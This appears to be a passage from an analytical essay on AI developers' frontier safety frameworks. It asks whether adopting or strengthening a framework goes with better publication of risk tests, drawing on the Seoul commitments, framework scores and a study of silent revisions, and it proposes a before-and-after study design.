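In a medical trial, some of the patients who are supposed to take a drug never do. Comparing the people who took it with everyone else would be misleading, because people who take their pills tend to look after themselves in other ways. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone who was offered the drug, including those who never took it, with everyone who wasn't.

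The Seoul promise can serve as the offer. Signatories agreed to publish a framework, but some never did. Grouping companies by published framework leaves out those companies, which may be the least careful of the signatories. The table regroups the nine companies in the July 2026 Index and shows how many in each group had published risk tests for both biology and hacking. The last column gives the probability that all the companies reporting tests would fall in the first group if companies were assigned to groups at random.

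| Comparison | First group reporting tests | Second group reporting tests | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework or no framework | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0.8% |
| Signed at Seoul or did not | 5 of 7 | 0 of 2 | 17% |
| Signed without already having a framework, or did not sign | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 40% |

The difference remains in the second row but is much weaker, because Mistral and Z.ai now count against the signatories. The third row is the fairest test of the Seoul promise itself because it excludes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They had frameworks before the summit, so signing couldn't have caused them to adopt one. The remaining signatories are Meta, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai, and two of the four reported tests.

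The analogy with a trial is loose because companies chose whether to sign. In some cases, signing may have followed adoption. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments in February 2025, just before the French summit, and Magic had already published its policy by then. MiniMax and 01.AI signed days before the deadline and had still not published a framework when METR compiled its list. The regrouping nevertheless shows that promising a framework was not enough, and that part of the neat split between adopters and non-adopters comes from sorting companies by whether they kept a promise.

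### Do better frameworks go with better records?

If frameworks cause better reporting, companies with stronger frameworks should have better records. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the text of all twelve frameworks. Five of the twelve companies also have a risk-assessment grade in the Index. The December 2025 grades are the best ones to compare with these scores, because most of these companies have since revised their frameworks.

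| Company | Framework score | Risk-assessment grade, December 2025 | Publication record in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B | On time for every main release |
| OpenAI | 33% | B | One late card and one missing card, then on time |
| Meta | 21% | D | Few results for Llama 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then on time |
| xAI | 16% | D | None for Grok 3, late for Grok 4, then on time |

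The two rankings mostly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With only five companies, agreement at least this close would happen by chance one time in ten. The framework scores match the publication record less well. OpenAI's framework scored far higher than Google's, yet both companies had serious lapses that spring.

Google and Meta show how far a company's framework can differ from its practice. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google's because it described threats in more detail and made firmer promises about monitoring models after release. Google's relied more on phrases like "if deemed necessary". But Google published much more about Gemini 2.5 Pro than Meta did about Llama 4. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring documents at face value can overrate a company that promises a lot and doesn't follow through.

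The other seven frameworks scored 24 percent (G42), 18 (Microsoft and Amazon), 16 (Nvidia), 11 (Magic), 10 (Naver) and 8 (Cohere). SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third of the twelve. The Index doesn't grade any of these companies, so there is no equally good record to compare with their scores. The little evidence available doesn't support the case for frameworks. Cohere, which scored lowest, had no framework until a year after it published one of the better evaluation reports in the survey by Staufer and colleagues.

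Even a clear correlation would not show whether the framework or the testing came first, because a company with an experienced testing team can write a more detailed policy. The range of frameworks is also narrow. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 54 percent, and no company comes near that. Finding that the existing frameworks have no effect would therefore be weak evidence about what a strict one could do.

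### Frameworks change after companies adopt them

Frameworks differ from one another, though the discussion so far has treated adopting one as the same step for every company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several differences, including how often companies must test and how large a safety margin they leave below a threshold. One company may promise to delete a dangerous model's weights while another promises only to pause its development.

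Each company's framework also changes over time, often in ways that are hard to notice. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every retrievable public version of the twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For each important change, Zhu checked whether a reader could have learned of it from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post.

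Companies published such an account for eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were xAI's. Of the important changes in the eight revisions with accounts, 64 percent were "silent" by a strict standard, under which the account must make clear that a commitment changed and in which direction. By a lenient standard, which accepts a vague mention of the general topic, 30 percent were silent. The new text was always public, so a reader could have found the changes by comparing the versions.

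Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research originally gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress as an example. The company replaced this with progress faster than "historical rates", which is harder to check, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. In the next version of its framework, it kept only a discretionary clause on outside testing and did not list the change among the twelve items in its changelog.

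Of the existing commitments that changed, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments, and counting those as improvements would lower the share to 48 percent. An AI model did the first round of coding, other AI models checked it, and no person coded the changes independently of Zhu. The AI coders often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the lenient figure is the safer of the two.

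Because of these revisions, we can't infer much from a company's adoption date about what it was committed to a year later. The revisions also allow a rough test. If frameworks affect reporting, it should improve when a framework gets stronger and decline when it gets weaker. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and weakened, removed or moved only 11, and the company's reporting improved greatly at around the same time. xAI's June 2026 revision weakened, removed or moved 24 commitments and strengthened 10, and the company's next cards were harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern, because its February 2026 revision weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, yet the company kept publishing detailed results and later gave METR far more access than before. Perhaps the text of a framework matters less at a company whose staff would run the tests anyway.

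### A study that could give a better answer

A stronger study would compare individual releases instead of companies. For each major model, researchers would record when the public could first use it, when its system card appeared, which dangers the card covered, whether the weights were open, and which framework version and laws applied. The main outcome could be the documentation lag, the time between public release and the card's publication, which researchers can calculate without a panel of reviewers.

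The researchers would then compare each adopting company's record before and after it adopted a framework, and subtract the change at companies that never adopted one. Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer, published test results on time for two of its six releases before adopting a framework and for five of six afterwards. Over the same period, a rival without a framework went from one in six to two in six. Halden improved by 50 percentage points and the rival by 17, so the estimated effect of the framework is 33 points. This method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the companies, such as Halden's more cautious founders, and of any trend that affected both equally. It doesn't remove the effect of a change that happened only at Halden, such as the arrival of a new head of safety who wrote the framework and also insisted on better cards.

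Researchers would need to settle some choices before looking at the results. One is how to treat a model that never gets a card. GPT-4.1 had gone 600 days without one by 5 December 2026, and leaving it out would make OpenAI look more punctual than it was. The study should count it as a delay that is still running. Another choice, which can matter just as much, is when a company adopted its framework. If the study dates xAI's adoption to its draft of February 2025, Grok 3 and Grok 4 count as failures under a framework, but if it uses the final version from that August, they count as the poor record from which xAI improved.

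The greatest obstacle is the small number of cases. Only twelve companies had adopted a framework by the end of 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that over half of the frameworks dated from that year. Several appeared within days of one another, before the French summit. The effect of adoption would be hard to separate from the effect of anything else that changed in early 2025, such as the extra competition after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Legal duties began in Europe that August and in California the following January, so companies that adopted a framework in February had only about six months before a law backed it. In that time Meta released one main family of models, Llama 4.

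Adding more releases wouldn't solve this, because ten releases from one company mostly reflect the same staff and habits. If six companies had enough releases before and after adopting a framework, and frameworks made no difference, each company would be about as likely to get worse as to improve. All six would improve by luck about 1.6 percent of the time, so that result would be fairly convincing evidence. But at least five would improve by luck about 11 percent of the time, so one exception would leave the matter in doubt. Zhu dealt with a similar shortage by listing all 56 ways of dividing eight revisions into the two groups being compared and checking how unusual the real division was. That method suits small samples, but the evidence they provide is still limited.

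Evidence from inside the companies might therefore be more useful than better statistics. Test plans and emails would show whether staff ran a test because the framework required it, and whether anyone had proposed skipping it. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to see some of this. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment, for instance six months after making it. Companies would have a reason to make themselves look good, but readers could check a claim that a particular test was new against the company's earlier cards.

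Companies that adopt a framework later would offer another chance to test whether frameworks explain the difference. Mistral and Z.ai have not yet published the frameworks they promised at Seoul, and Moonshot has begun to describe something like a threshold. Researchers who record now what these companies publish with each release will have a baseline if any of them adopts a framework.
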